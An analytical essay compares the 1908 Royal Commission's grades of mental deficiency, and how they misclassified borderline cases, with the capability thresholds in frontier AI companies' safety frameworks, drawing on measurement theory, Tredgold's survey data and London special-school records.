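# The 1908 grades of mental deficiency and AI capability thresholds: how coarse grades misplace borderline cases

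## Grades, cut-points and borderline cases

In 1908 a British Royal Commission sorted people with "mental deficiency" into three grades. The term then meant lasting intellectual disability from birth or an early age. From most to least severe, the grades were idiots, imbeciles and the feeble-minded. These words, now offensive, were official medical and legal terms. In the following decades, officials used such grades to help decide which schools children attended and which people lived under supervision or in detention.

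Since 2023, companies that build the most advanced AI models have sorted them in a similar way, using capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to give a novice real help towards making a biological weapon, at which the company says a model needs stronger safeguards.

The 1908 grades and AI capability thresholds both turn a matter of degree into a few labels and attach consequences to those labels. With any such measuring device, a case near the line between two labels may get the wrong one, or there may be no correct label for it. The comparison is an analogy between the devices, and does not imply that AI developers borrowed from the Commission or that the people whom officials classified resemble software.

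No author appears to have compared the 1908 grades with AI capability thresholds in print. The nearest published work concerns IQ tests and benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers score AI models. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Making Intelligence*, argued that both depend on judgements about which abilities are worth having, because someone must choose the tasks and sometimes weight them to produce an overall ranking. Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, traced how people used rankings of mental ability to justify colonial rule and eugenics, and suggested that this history still influences debates about AI. The essayist Audrey Watters covers similar ground more polemically in *Intelligence Testing Regimes and Theatrics*, where she compares AI benchmarking with the tests that psychologists devised to identify "feeble minded" children. Cave and Watters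 both rely on a historical link between intelligence testing and AI, but an analogy between the grading schemes does not require one.

### Ordinal grades

The standard vocabulary for grades comes from the American psychologist S. S. Stevens. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether anyone could measure human sensation, and ended up disagreeing about what "measurement" meant. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), Stevens defined measurement broadly as assigning numerals to things according to rules, then asked what people can validly conclude from each kind of rule.

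Stevens distinguished four kinds of scale. A nominal scale uses numerals only as names, like the numbers on football shirts. An ordinal scale adds rank, so a higher numeral means more of something. An interval scale, such as Centigrade temperature, adds equal steps, and a ratio scale, such as length, adds a true zero. Stevens gave the hardness of minerals as the classic example of an ordinal scale and also listed scales of intelligence.

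An ordinal grade gives a rank order but not the distance between ranks. Stevens's test is which changes of numeral leave the scale intact. An ordinal scale stays intact under any increasing function *f*, since *a* < *b* exactly when *f*(*a*) < *f*(*b*). If we renumber three grades from 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 2 and 50, their order stays the same, but the gap between the top two grows from 1 to 48 because the numbering has changed, not the things graded.

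Renumbering the grades also changes their average. If one case sits in each grade, the mean is 2 under the old numbering and about 17.7 under the new one, but the median case stays the same. Stevens would still allow averages of ordinal data because they are often useful in practice, but he warned that they mislead to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Statisticians have since disputed how far his types of scale should dictate the choice of statistical method, but either way, "one grade higher" has no fixed size.

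Suppose an atlas calls any rise under 100 metres a hillock, any from 100 metres up to 600 a hill, and any of 600 metres or more a mountain. The figures 100 and 600 are cut-points, the places on the underlying scale where one grade ends and the next begins. Summits of 599 and 601 metres are one grade apart, while summits of 101 and 599 metres share a grade although their heights differ by nearly 500 metres. Someone who has only the labels cannot tell whether a summit one grade higher than another is two metres taller or, as with Everest and a modest hill, more than eight thousand.

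AI researchers have built scales with the same property. BusinessWorld's *What we need to talk about when we talk about AI* (2023) describes levels of general AI ability proposed by a team at Google DeepMind. A "Competent" system performs at the standard of the top 50% of skilled adults, an "Expert" one outperforms 90% of them, a "Virtuoso" 99% and a "Superhuman" one all of them. The steps between these cut-points are 40, 9 and 1 percentage points. These figures don't measure distances in ability, because a percentile is a rank. It shows what share of people a system outperforms, but not by how much. The gap in ability between Expert and Virtuoso could well be larger than the gap between Competent and Expert.

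### Why institutions grade at all

Grades discard a lot of information, but an institution that recorded only exact measurements would still face many discrete decisions. A school admits a child or does not, a hospital detains a patient or does not, and a company releases a model on a given day or holds it back. However fine the measurement, somebody must convert it into one of a few actions, and a cut-point is a written rule for that conversion.

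Around 1915 the American psychologist F. Kuhlmann surveyed the definitions of feeble-mindedness then in use. He linked the growing need for practical criteria to the many laws about committing people to institutions and keeping them there. He also complained of "multiple and discordant standards" for classifying borderline and doubtful cases, where a written standard is most needed.

Written grades are more consistent than case-by-case discretion, because two officials who apply the same cut-point to the same measurement reach the same answer. An outsider can also check whether they did. But a decision with two outcomes needs only one cut-point, so these advantages don't justify adding grades that lead to no further action. Nor do they justify discarding the measurement once the grade is assigned. An official who knows only that a summit is classed as a mountain has no reason to ask for a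 second survey, even if the summit was measured at 601 metres, give or take five.

Even when a decision is discrete, someone must also judge where the line should fall. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li draw on the philosophical argument from inductive risk: when mistakes have serious social consequences, those consequences should influence how much evidence people demand before they accept a conclusion. A cut-point therefore reflects a judgement about which mistake is worse. Grading too severely may be the worse mistake for a person at the edge of a grade that permits detention, while grading too leniently may be worse for a model that might help someone build a weapon.

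### Thresholds written in advance

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy linking capability thresholds to safeguards. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, traces the history of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first policy began that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, and nine of those policies contained capability thresholds.

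Under these policies, the developer first sets out a threat model, which is a plausible route by which a model could contribute to catastrophe. The most common threat models involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. The developer then works out what ability a model would need for the threat to be possible, and that ability becomes the threshold. Staff test models with methods meant to draw out their full abilities and compare the results with the threshold. If a model comes close, the developer tightens security around its weights (the files needed to run a copy) and restricts what users can do with it. Most of the policies also include conditions for stopping deployment or development if the safeguards fall short.

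Developers could have based their thresholds on something other than capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the options in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). It describes risk thresholds, which cap the estimated probability and scale of harm, as most directly tied to what matters but very hard to apply without historical data. Limits on the computing power used in training are easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Capability thresholds fall in between, and the Forum calls them an effective compromise. They are still a proxy for risk, because the harm a model does also depends on who uses it and how.

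The case for fixing the line in advance is that the rule is then harder to bend later. The Frontier Model Forum warns that without such a rule, safety decisions "may become more ad hoc". Some safeguards also take so long to build that a developer must start before the danger arrives. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it described the original as a set of if-then commitments and an internal "forcing function". If a model passed a certain level, Anthropic could launch it only with stricter safeguards. Anthropic says this worked to a degree, because the rule pushed the company to develop better filters against weapons-related requests, which it switched on in May 2025.

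Legislators have also adopted thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework covering how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to set "measurable" risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

A company can rewrite its own voluntary rules, so writing them in advance may not make them much harder to bend. Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to certain safeguards whatever its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations if other developers do not. Its reason is that if one developer pauses alone, less careful developers may set the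 pace. The Midas Project tracks changes to these policies across the industry, and its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports a consistent pattern in which commitments seem to give way when they conflict with releasing a model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) likewise finds that the frameworks have "weak teeth". Outsiders cannot prevent such changes, but a written policy gives them a record to check. Anthropic (2026), for example, posts recent versions of its policy with marked-up comparisons.

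### Four reasons why a case is hard to place

A borderline case is one so close to a cut-point that the definition or the evidence does not settle its grade. Cases can be borderline for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

**Vagueness.** A definition is vague when it leaves some cases unsettled even if all the facts are known, so better measurement does not help. Suppose the atlas gave no figures and defined a mountain as a large, steep rise of land. A surveyor could map a 550-metre ridge to the centimetre and still not know whether to call it a mountain. Several AI thresholds are vague in this way. OpenAI, for example, places its "High" threshold at capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve companies' policies, calls this kind of wording vague and notes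 that no probabilities accompany it. A definition can also leave out something essential. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that thresholds for cyberattack often don't specify whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert, and the same model could fall on different sides of the threshold depending on the user.

**Measurement error.** If the atlas restores its 600-metre line, its grades are no longer vague. But when an altimeter may be off by five metres, a reading of 598 doesn't show which side of the line a summit is on. This uncertainty comes from the gap between the observed score and the true value, and the remedy is more or better measurement.

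In practice, poor measurement and loose definitions often occur together. Pepper Stetler recounts in the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Trumpian “Common Sense” and the History of IQ Tests* that before intelligence tests, doctors diagnosed by appearance, symptoms and intuition, so one physician's "idiot" could be another's "imbecile". Either poor observation or a loose definition could produce that disagreement. Anthropic reported a comparable problem in 2026. Its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but the company could not establish whether they had passed them, and it called this a "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic blamed the immature science of model evaluation. That can be only part of the explanation, because its threshold for biological and chemical weapons depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training. Even with a perfect measurement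 of how much the model helps, someone would still have to decide whether that much is significant.

Combining several abilities into one grade requires a decision about how much each ability counts. Similarly, exact measurements of a broad plateau at 900 metres and a steeper, jagged crag at 500 do not settle which is more mountainous until somebody decides how much steepness is worth a metre of height. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's website, identifies a "linear model" behind much discussion of AI, in which all intelligent beings have a place on one scale from less to more intelligent. Benchmarks often build such a scale by combining scores. SuperGLUE, a well-known test of language ability, averages eight tasks into a single score, and Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that the selection and weighting of tasks always reflect what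 the designers value. The OECD instead reports AI capability levels separately in nine domains, from language to robotics. This keeps differences between abilities visible, but anyone who must make a single decision based on the nine levels still has to weigh them.

A case can change grade because the cut-point moves or because the case itself changes. If an atlas raises its minimum height for mountains to 650 metres, a 620-metre mountain becomes a hill. Erosion can have the same effect while the minimum stays the same. Both kinds of change can affect how AI models are classified. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, though not all of them necessarily changed a threshold. Anthropic has also observed that by the time a long laboratory study of one model is finished, more powerful models are available.

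A threshold can also shift without any change to its wording. Many thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available help. If that help includes last year's AI models, it becomes easier each year for a new model to stay below the threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that this can gradually normalise risks that people would once have thought intolerable, since each model adds only a little to the one before. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical threats guards against this by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021.

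## The Royal Commission's three grades of 1908

The British grades of 1908 depended partly on whether a person could earn a living, which varies with the state of trade. Their boundaries could therefore shift without anyone rewriting them, as can those of an AI threshold based on uplift. The Royal Commission on the Care and Control of the Feeble-Minded, which adopted these grades, sat from 1904 to 1908, first under the Marquis of Bath and then under the Earl of Radnor. The *Minutes of evidence, appendices, and reports of the Royal Commission* (1908) fill eight volumes, with questions to witnesses numbered up to 35,004.

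Fry, Galton and colleagues (1909) condensed the Commission's findings into a short book for the general public, *The Problem of the Feeble-Minded*. One of the Commissioners read the proofs, so the book is a good guide to the definitions and figures. But its writers wanted Parliament to act on the Commission's proposals, and it presents the evidence from their side.

### The terms before 1904

The ranking predated the Commission. The royal warrant that created the Commission in September 1904 and gave it its instructions already referred to idiots and to "imbecile, feeble-minded or defective persons".

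The words had become more precise over the previous half-century. Before an Act of 1867, according to *England's First State "Imbecile Asylums"*, people used "imbecile" loosely for any weakness of mind, including senile dementia, and reserved "idiot" for the most severe disabilities. The three-part hierarchy was in use by 1866, though some later accounts credit Sir Charles Trevelyan with it in 1876. The *Idiots Act 1886* was the first statute to distinguish lunatics, idiots and imbeciles. Its stated purpose was to provide facilities for the "care, education, and training" of idiots and imbeciles.

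The feeble-minded became an official concern a little later, largely through the schools. Bartlett (2002), in a review of a history of the subject, lists the founding of special schools in the 1890s, a Charity Organisation Society report of 1893 and government committees in 1896 and 1898. An Act of 1899 defined "defective" children as those whom ordinary schools could not properly teach but who were neither imbecile nor merely dull or backward. The medical officer of the London County Council (1904) was already writing of the feeble-minded and of a small class "now termed 'moral imbeciles'". American writers used "feeble-minded" for all the grades together, according to a later medical officer's report from the London County Council.

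The Royal College of Physicians of London, not the Commissioners, suggested the definitions of the three grades and of moral imbeciles. The Commission endorsed these definitions and tried to count the people they covered.

### The inquiry and its count

Of the Commission's twelve members, three held medical degrees, two were King's Counsel and two sat in Parliament. Several already ran or campaigned for the kind of provision they were to consider. One of the MPs chaired the National Association for Promoting the Welfare of the Feeble-minded, the Reverend H. N. Burden managed a reformatory for inebriates, and Mrs Hume Pinsent chaired Birmingham's committee on special schools. The Commission heard 248 witnesses and collected reports from abroad, and five members visited the United States. In November 1906 a further warrant extended its brief to the authorities that supervised lunatics.

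The Commissioners found almost at once that no trustworthy figures existed, so they sent doctors to count mentally defective people in sixteen districts of the United Kingdom, with about 3.9 million inhabitants in total. Tredgold, a physician and medical expert to the Commission, describes the method in *Mental Deficiency (Amentia)* (1908). "Amentia" was his word for mental deficiency. Each doctor took one district and visited its elementary schools, workhouses, charitable homes, lodging-houses, prisons and asylums, then asked clergy, police, family doctors and charities about anyone else. Officials and charities dealt with the poor in most of these places, so the doctors were much less likely to hear of a well-off family's son who lived quietly at home.

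The Commission estimated from the returns that England and Wales had 149,628 mentally defective people, not counting certified lunatics, or 0.46% of a population of about 32.5 million. It judged 66,509 of them, or 44%, to be "urgently in need of provision". This figure combined people who were "improperly, unsuitably or unkindly cared for" with people whose habits made them a danger to their neighbours, so it does not separate those who needed help from those the Commission mainly wanted to control.

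Tredgold reworked the same returns and got a total of 138,529. He left out epileptics of sound mind, whom he says the Commission had included. To scale up from the districts, he assumed that mental deficiency varied with certified insanity from place to place. His total includes 8,654 idiots, 25,096 imbeciles and 54,114 feeble-minded adults, which leaves about 50,700 feeble-minded children. About three-quarters of his total were in the mildest grade, which was the hardest to tell apart from ordinary dullness.

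The average rate across the sixteen districts was 3.28 per 1,000 inhabitants, but rates ranged from 1.10 in Cork to 4.68 in Lincolnshire. Here are Tredgold's rates per 1,000 for six of the districts. Some of his totals slightly exceed the sum of the grades.

| District | Idiots | Imbeciles | Feeble-minded adults | Feeble-minded children | All grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cork | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 1.10 |
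| Hull | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 1.35 |
| Manchester | 0.05 | 0.32 | 1.20 | 2.10 | 3.74 |
| Wiltshire | 0.35 | 0.69 | 2.20 | 0.90 | 4.25 |
| Somerset | 0.18 | 1.00 | 2.10 | 1.10 | 4.54 |
| Lincolnshire | 0.44 | 0.98 | 1.40 | 1.70 | 4.68 |

Tredgold thought that "different personal equations", meaning differences between the investigators, explained only a slight part of this variation, because in many cases the gaps were too large. But nobody can say how large a gap these differences could produce without knowing how far two doctors would disagree about the same people. He also noted that districts with high rates of mental deficiency tended to have high rates of insanity in the Lunacy Commissioners' annual reports. This is better evidence, because different officials compiled those reports. Even so, a district with plenty of asylum places and doctors who readily certified patients might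 have returned high figures for both.

Each district had its own investigator, so the returns don't show how much of the variation came from the places and how much from the doctors. Some of the fourfold range was probably real. But Tredgold could not explain why rates differed so much between areas with similar physical, social and industrial conditions, and inconsistent grading would produce such differences.

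In Manchester the rate of feeble-mindedness among children was nearly twice the rate among adults, while in Wiltshire the adult rate was more than twice the children's. Tredgold found this puzzling, because feeble-minded adults "are but grown-up defective children". He suspected that many of the town children had only fallen behind in their development because of poor food, bad air and neglect, and would later catch up. He also believed that competition for work drove feeble-minded adults out of the towns or into the workhouse. If he was right about the children, the count included many with no permanent disability.

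### Three definitions and several different tests

All three definitions require a mental defect dating from birth or an early age. Idiots could not guard themselves against common physical dangers, such as those that would stop parents leaving a young child alone. Imbeciles could guard themselves but could not earn their own living. Feeble-minded people might earn a living "under favourable circumstances", but either could not compete "on equal terms with their normal fellows" or could not manage themselves and their affairs "with ordinary prudence".

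The grades run from most to least severe, but their tests concern different abilities. Staying away from fire and deep water takes perception and foresight. Earning a living takes some strength or skill and somebody willing to pay for it, while handling money prudently takes judgement and having some money. These tests produce a single ranking only if people always lose the abilities in the same order, so that anyone who can earn can also recognise danger. Tredgold describes a feeble-minded woman who did her daily work in a workhouse laundry very well, until a nurse gave her a baby to wash and she killed it by using boiling water. She did not strictly fail the test for idiots, because the danger was to someone else, but her case shows that a person can do routine work well and still fail to recognise an obvious danger.

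The line between idiots and imbeciles is the firmest, because the dangers of fire and water don't depend on the economy. It is still vague, since the definition doesn't settle the grade of someone who avoids fire but steps in front of carts, or who is safe at home but not in the street.

The tests for the higher grades apply to adults. No child of eight earns a living or manages his affairs, as the London County Council report points out, so doctors who graded children needed other tests. Tredgold looked for common sense, which is sensible to observe but is a proxy for the earning ability in the definition. In one trial, two children had to fetch a flower from the garden in pouring rain. The feeble-minded child opened the door, paused, and picked up an umbrella. The imbecile child set off without an umbrella, but opened one when somebody called him back and gave it to him.

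### A good year and a bad year

The line between imbeciles and the feeble-minded depends on what counts as "favourable circumstances", which the definitions leave open. Suppose a man needs ten shillings a week to live, and his abilities stay the same from year to year. In a good year, a builder with more orders than labourers pays him eleven to carry bricks. In a bad year, the builder lets him go, nobody else will hire him, and he earns nothing.

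If "incapable of earning" refers to his present situation, he is feeble-minded in the good year and an imbecile in the bad one. If it refers to what he could earn in the best imaginable circumstances, he is feeble-minded in both years. But a generous enough employer would pay for any simple task, so almost everybody who can carry one out would also be feeble-minded, and hardly anyone would be an imbecile. An examiner could instead judge the man by ordinary circumstances, but would have to decide which of the two years was ordinary. Examining the man further would not help with that decision, so the difficulty is vagueness, not measurement error.

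The definitions also require that he fail to earn because of a mental defect, but in a slump many ordinary labourers lose their jobs too. Dr Smalley, a medical officer for the Prison Commission, gave evidence that feeble-minded workers were "the first to be discharged when work is slack". Such a man loses his job because trade is bad and because he is slower than the others, and he would have kept it if either had been different. An examiner who attributes the loss only to his mind, or only to the slump, leaves out one of the two causes.

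Tredgold knew a man of 22 who had lost several jobs, mostly as an errand boy, because he was not competent to do them. A printing office then took him on, largely out of charity, and he came to earn about thirteen shillings a week with overtime. Tredgold classed him as feeble-minded. If the printer had been less kind, the man would have had a record of earning nothing. Where such a man lived could also have changed his grade. Tredgold wrote that in villages these men helped with the hay or scared birds in return for their keep and a shilling or two a week, whereas competition in towns pushed them towards the workhouse.

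The line between the feeble-minded and everyone else depended on the observer's idea of normal people and ordinary prudence. Tredgold measured people against the duties of "that position of life to which" they were born, so a labourer's son and a banker's son with the same abilities could fall on different sides of the line. He also thought that feeble-minded people from rich families often passed unnoticed as long as somebody supervised them. A Somerset shopkeeper's daughter inherited enough cottage property to live on, but nobody looked after her interests, and her relatives and acquaintances cheated her out of all of it. If a trustee had managed the cottages for her, her disability might have gone unnoticed.

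Because of the word "or" in this definition, the "feeble-minded" grade includes people with very different needs. One person may work as well as anyone but give his wages to anyone who asks, so he needs someone to look after his money. Another may be careful with money but too slow to keep a job, so he needs suitable work.

Tredgold believed that "a great and impassable gulf" separated the dullest normal person from the mildest deficient one, because he regarded deficiency as a disease of the brain. If he was right, every hard case near the line would be the result of poor measurement, and a good enough examination would settle it. But his evidence came from examining the brains of dead patients under a microscope. He found irregular and undeveloped nerve cells in the brains of deficient people, though he acknowledged that some undeveloped cells occur in normal adult brains too. He had no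 such evidence for living patients, and he warned that distinguishing a mildly defective child from a generally dull one would need all of a doctor's skill and experience.

### The other six classes

The three grades were part of a list of nine classes. The other six were persons of unsound mind, or lunatics; the mentally infirm, whose faculties had decayed through age or illness; moral imbeciles; and mentally defective people who were also epileptic, inebriate, or deaf or blind. In Stevens's terms, most of this list is a nominal scale, because it names kinds of people without ranking them. Some of these classes also overlap with the three grades. A deaf man whose mental defect prevented him from earning a living fitted the definition of an imbecile and also belonged to the class for the deaf.

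Moral imbeciles were people who from an early age combined some mental defect with "strong vicious or criminal propensities" that punishment did little to deter. The definition sets no level of severity for the defect, so a moral imbecile might be more or less able than a feeble-minded person. It also invites a circular argument, in which repeated offending is taken as evidence of a defect that is then used to explain the offending. One witness, Dr Winder, who ran the state reformatory for inebriates at Aylesbury, came close to admitting this by saying that it was extremely difficult to tell patients who were violent because of mental instability from those who simply behaved badly.

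### Clinical impression as evidence

Doctors placed people in these grades by judgement. Scored intelligence tests came into use only later, and Tredgold wrote that there was "no single psychological test" for a mentally defective child. He advised doctors to take the family's and the child's histories, examine the child physically, and then talk to the child. He thought this skill came only from long acquaintance with such children. He approvingly quoted a colleague, Francis Warner, who thought that a trained observer could read a child's face, eye movements and posture "as quickly as a printed line".

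Experienced observers may well have been right about most severe cases, but the physical signs they relied on were weak evidence. Tredgold cites observations by T. S. Clouston, who found deformed palates in 61% of idiots and 19% of the ordinary population. That is a large difference, but idiots were rare. At Tredgold's rate of 0.25 per 1,000, a million people would include about 250 idiots, and about 150 of them would have a deformed palate, compared with about 190,000 other people. Tredgold accepted that a single anomaly meant little, but he gave considerable weight to two or three together.

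School reports could mislead too. A country teacher presented two brothers, aged ten and twelve, to Tredgold as very bad cases of defect because they could hardly do the simplest sum. He found that they knew all about cows, corn and birds' nests, and he classed them as normal. Other teachers had sent him children who only needed an eye doctor, and one who was ill with tuberculosis. In these cases his examination corrected the teachers' reports, which is a point in favour of expert judgement.

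Witnesses from prisons and reformatories were often less careful. The medical officer of Pentonville prison reported that only 35 of 389 young offenders could read and write well, and felt that he could "safely assign 40 per cent." to the feeble-minded. But their reading also depended on their schooling, and he himself mentioned their poor upbringing. Dr Kerr, of the London County Council, illustrated the need for custody with notes on pupils at a special school. One boy was "a perfect terror" who stole sweets and toys from other children. Such notes describe how much trouble a child caused, but little of what he could understand or do.

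Winder, at Aylesbury, considered 25% of his patients to be "definitely and undoubtedly feeble-minded". He said the figure would certainly be more than 70% if the term covered everyone with an uncontrollable temper, perverted morals or feeble reasoning. The wider definition nearly tripled the number, even though the observer and the patients were the same. The heads of two other reformatories put the share of mentally defective inmates at 50% and 70%. Their inmates may have differed, but Winder's estimates show that the definition alone could produce a difference of that size.

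The definitions also required mental deficiency to be permanent, which no examiner could observe. A child who caught up was therefore considered never to have been deficient. Tredgold admitted that in some children only special training would reveal whether the delay was temporary, and advised doctors to make a provisional diagnosis. The London County Council report objected that people who called mental defect lifelong and incurable were using a definition that excluded anyone who had materially benefited from education. It added that they had to admit they could not diagnose the milder cases with certainty at an early age.

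### Protection and eugenics

The Commissioners had found neglect. Special classes existed only in some places, and nobody looked after the pupils when they left. Courts gave mentally disabled people one short prison sentence after another, although punishment made no difference to them. At Parkhurst prison, Smalley reported, feeble-minded convicts worked willingly in the gardens and rarely broke the rules. Their difficulties returned on release, when the societies that helped former prisoners were generally reluctant to accept them. The law also had no good provision for offenders who, as a senior Home Office official pointed out, were not legally insane but were not fully responsible for what they did.

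The Commission and its supporters combined this case for protection with a theory of heredity. Fry and colleagues wrote in the preface they published with the abstract that mental defects were hereditary and the feeble-minded were "prolific", so their share of the population was growing ever faster and threatened "the race" with deterioration. The Commissioners warned that habitual offenders would "propagate a feeble-minded progeny". Kerr wanted to fingerprint every child in a special class because he expected the police or the maternity hospitals to encounter many of them later.

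The evidence for this theory was much weaker than the evidence of neglect. A single count cannot establish a trend, and the Commissioners had said that there were no trustworthy earlier figures to compare with theirs. Tredgold found that over 80% of people in the severer grades came from families with a marked history of nervous or mental disease, while other investigators reported figures from 42% to about 75%. He attributed the difference to his more thorough interviews, but of the several thousand cases he had access to, he could use only the little over 200 that had detailed family histories. In mild cases there was also a risk of circularity, because Tredgold advised doctors to treat a strongly "morbid" family history as a sign of real defect when a child's condition was in doubt. Any later survey of children graded this way would find a good deal of morbid heredity, because the doctors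 had used it to select them.

The protective and eugenic arguments both supported long and continuous control. Both also made overlooking a case seem the worse mistake, because it would leave a person neglected or, in the eugenic view, lead to more defective children. Tredgold weighed the mistakes differently when a child was on the borderline between feeble-mindedness and imbecility. The alternative to a special school was often the workhouse or the county asylum, so he thought it kinder to give the child the benefit of the doubt. His advice follows the argument from inductive risk by taking into account the harm a wrong classification could do.

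### How historians explain the category

The fullest account of the mildest grade's origins is the historian Mark Jackson's *The Borderland of Imbecility* (2000), which covers roughly 1890 to 1913. Bartlett summarises the argument in his review. Jackson describes how feeble-mindedness became a separate category and a public problem in those years, and how much doctors drew on lay opinion. Photographs helped to establish the idea that mental deficiency was visible in a face. The feeble-minded also became the new "social residuum", the group at the bottom of society whom respectable people blamed for crime and decay, as earlier generations had blamed the chronically poor.

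This fits the Commission's evidence well. Many of the witnesses worked in prisons, asylums and reformatories, and their descriptions of feeble-minded people repeatedly mention theft, drink and vagrancy. But Bartlett doubts that such language was new. In 1851 an asylum casebook in Leicester described a patient as idle, dissolute and full of "animal cunning".

Bartlett also questions how much influence doctors had. Jackson gives them a pivotal part in the reform movement, but Bartlett replies that doctors could be vocal without being influential, and that officials, charities and families all had a say. Mary Dendy, a leading campaigner, was not a doctor. In support, Bartlett counts only two doctors on the Commission, although the membership list that Fry and colleagues printed has "M.D." after three of the twelve names, which is still a minority. But the Royal College of Physicians supplied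 the definitions and doctors carried out the count, so medical opinion probably influenced the grades more than the policy as a whole.

Bartlett finds two gaps in Jackson's account that matter for judging the grades. Jackson explains what people meant by feeble-mindedness in general, but says little about how a doctor or official decided that a particular person was feeble-minded. Bartlett thinks that only local studies could answer this, and that practice may well have been inconsistent. The account also leaves unclear how many adults lost their liberty because of the new category. Workhouses had been able to confine "weak-minded" people since 1867, so some adults whom officials later called feeble-minded may already have been in an institution, classified under an older name.

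## How grades decided schooling and detention, 1899 to 1959

London's education records supply some of the local detail that Bartlett found missing, at least for children. According to Fry and colleagues, the city had 4,946 of the country's 9,082 special-school places in 1907. Its medical officers described their methods and results in annual reports.

These schools operated under the UK Parliament's *Elementary Education (Defective and Epileptic Children) Act 1899*, which allowed but did not require local authorities to open special schools. The Act applied the term "defective" only to children whom ordinary schools could not properly teach but who could benefit from special teaching, which ruled out imbecile children. An approved doctor had to certify each child. Parents could be fined up to £5 for failing to bring a child for examination when asked. If a special school was within reach,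 they had to send a certified child over seven to it.

### A child's route through London's schools

A head teacher started the process by nominating a child, often on the school doctor's advice. Most of the children were between seven and ten. In the examination London County Council described in 1911, the doctor took the child's history and looked for poor sight, deafness or illness that might explain the slow progress. Most doctors then asked the child to follow simple commands, match colours, recognise things in pictures and say what everyday objects were for. They usually added a little reading, writing and counting.

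At routine examinations a doctor saw about 25 children in a session. Doctors spent most of their time on doubtful cases and quickly passed those that seemed obvious, so the teacher's report was sometimes their only evidence of what a child had learned. The medical officer thought a teacher's record of failed lessons could count as "definite experimental evidence". But the examination was also supposed to check the teacher's opinion, and a doctor who had no time to test the child could not check it.

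If a borderline child was young enough, the doctor sent him back to the infants' department for a while, in case he was only developing late. Special schools generally took the others on probation. After probation, a child returned to an ordinary school, stayed in the special school until fourteen or sixteen, or was classed as an imbecile and left. The education authority had no school for imbecile children, and the poor-law guardians, who ran the workhouses, were responsible only for the destitute. Fry and colleagues report that some families left these children locked up alone all day, while others let them roam the streets.

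Here are London's results for 1904, from Fry and colleagues, and for 1911, from London County Council.

| Result of examination | 1904 | 1911 |
|---|---|---|
| Fit for ordinary school | 1,047 | 2,445 |
| Special school for mental defect | 1,728 | 1,974 |
| Imbecile | 143 | 112 |
| Invalid (in 1911, invalid or epileptic) | 828 | 2,176 |
| Blind, deaf, physically disabled or other | 815 | 1,610 |
| Children examined | 4,561 | 8,228 |

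The 1904 rows add up to the total. Another 44 children left as imbeciles after probation. The total excludes them, presumably because doctors had first examined them earlier. The 1911 rows add up to 89 more than the total because the Council counted some short-sighted and partly deaf children twice.

Between 1904 and 1911 the number of children examined rose 80%, but the number placed in special schools for mental defect rose only 14%. The medical officer wrote that the recent increase was mainly in invalids and "doubtful school cases". Teachers were apparently nominating many more children near the upper edge of the grade, and doctors were sending more of them back.

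Some children fitted none of the outcomes. London County Council reported that in April 1908 its special schools committee considered five pupils of the Leo Street school. Doctors could not certify them as ineducable, but they had made almost no progress for many months. Strangers could not understand one boy's speech. He could not count beyond four in March 1907, and by the following January he could count to ten. The Act did not define how much progress counted as benefit, so it was unclear from its wording whether learning six more numbers in ten months was enough.

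The Council excluded all five children in June. It later readmitted the boy at his parents' request, then excluded him again when a doctor certified him as ineducable. His family was not receiving poor relief, so the guardians had no responsibility for him either, and the medical officer expected that he would "now run the streets".

### Where different examiners drew the line

Other towns set different limits for admission to special schools. Fry and colleagues report that some authorities admitted only the most promising children, who were really dull or backward, while others increasingly turned these children away and accepted only "low-grade" ones. A child could therefore be too able for a special school in one town and not able enough in another. A Dr Melland found 65 imbecile children in the Manchester area. Eighteen were in ordinary schools, where they learned nothing, and 32 had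 never attended school or had permission to stay away.

In many places the grade made no difference to a child's schooling because there was no special school. In Somerset 153 defective children sat in ordinary classes. In a question recorded in Hansard, an MP said that only 51 of 308 education authorities had opened special schools or classes. He said these had about 12,000 pupils, out of an estimated 48,000 children who needed a place. An Act of 1914 turned the power to provide for defective children into a duty.

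London County Council also tested how far the result depended on the examination. In 1911 Dr Shrubsall, an assistant medical officer, re-examined 209 special-school pupils, taking about four times as long as usual over each. The council reported that eight of them (3.8%) seemed fit for ordinary school. The rate at routine examinations was 1.7%, which would have meant three or four children. The council attributed the difference partly to the extra time and partly to "personal equation", the term Tredgold had used for differences between investigators.

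Eight children are too few to give a reliable rate, and the medical officer took the results as support for the usual methods. But he also described a group of "disputable cases", children somewhat behind in intelligence and clearly behind in school subjects. Some were in special schools and more were in ordinary ones. If similar children were in both kinds of school, their placement probably depended a good deal on whether a teacher had nominated them. In 1908 the Council had estimated that about 900 special-school pupils, a fifth of the total, would do better in an intermediate school, but it had no such school.

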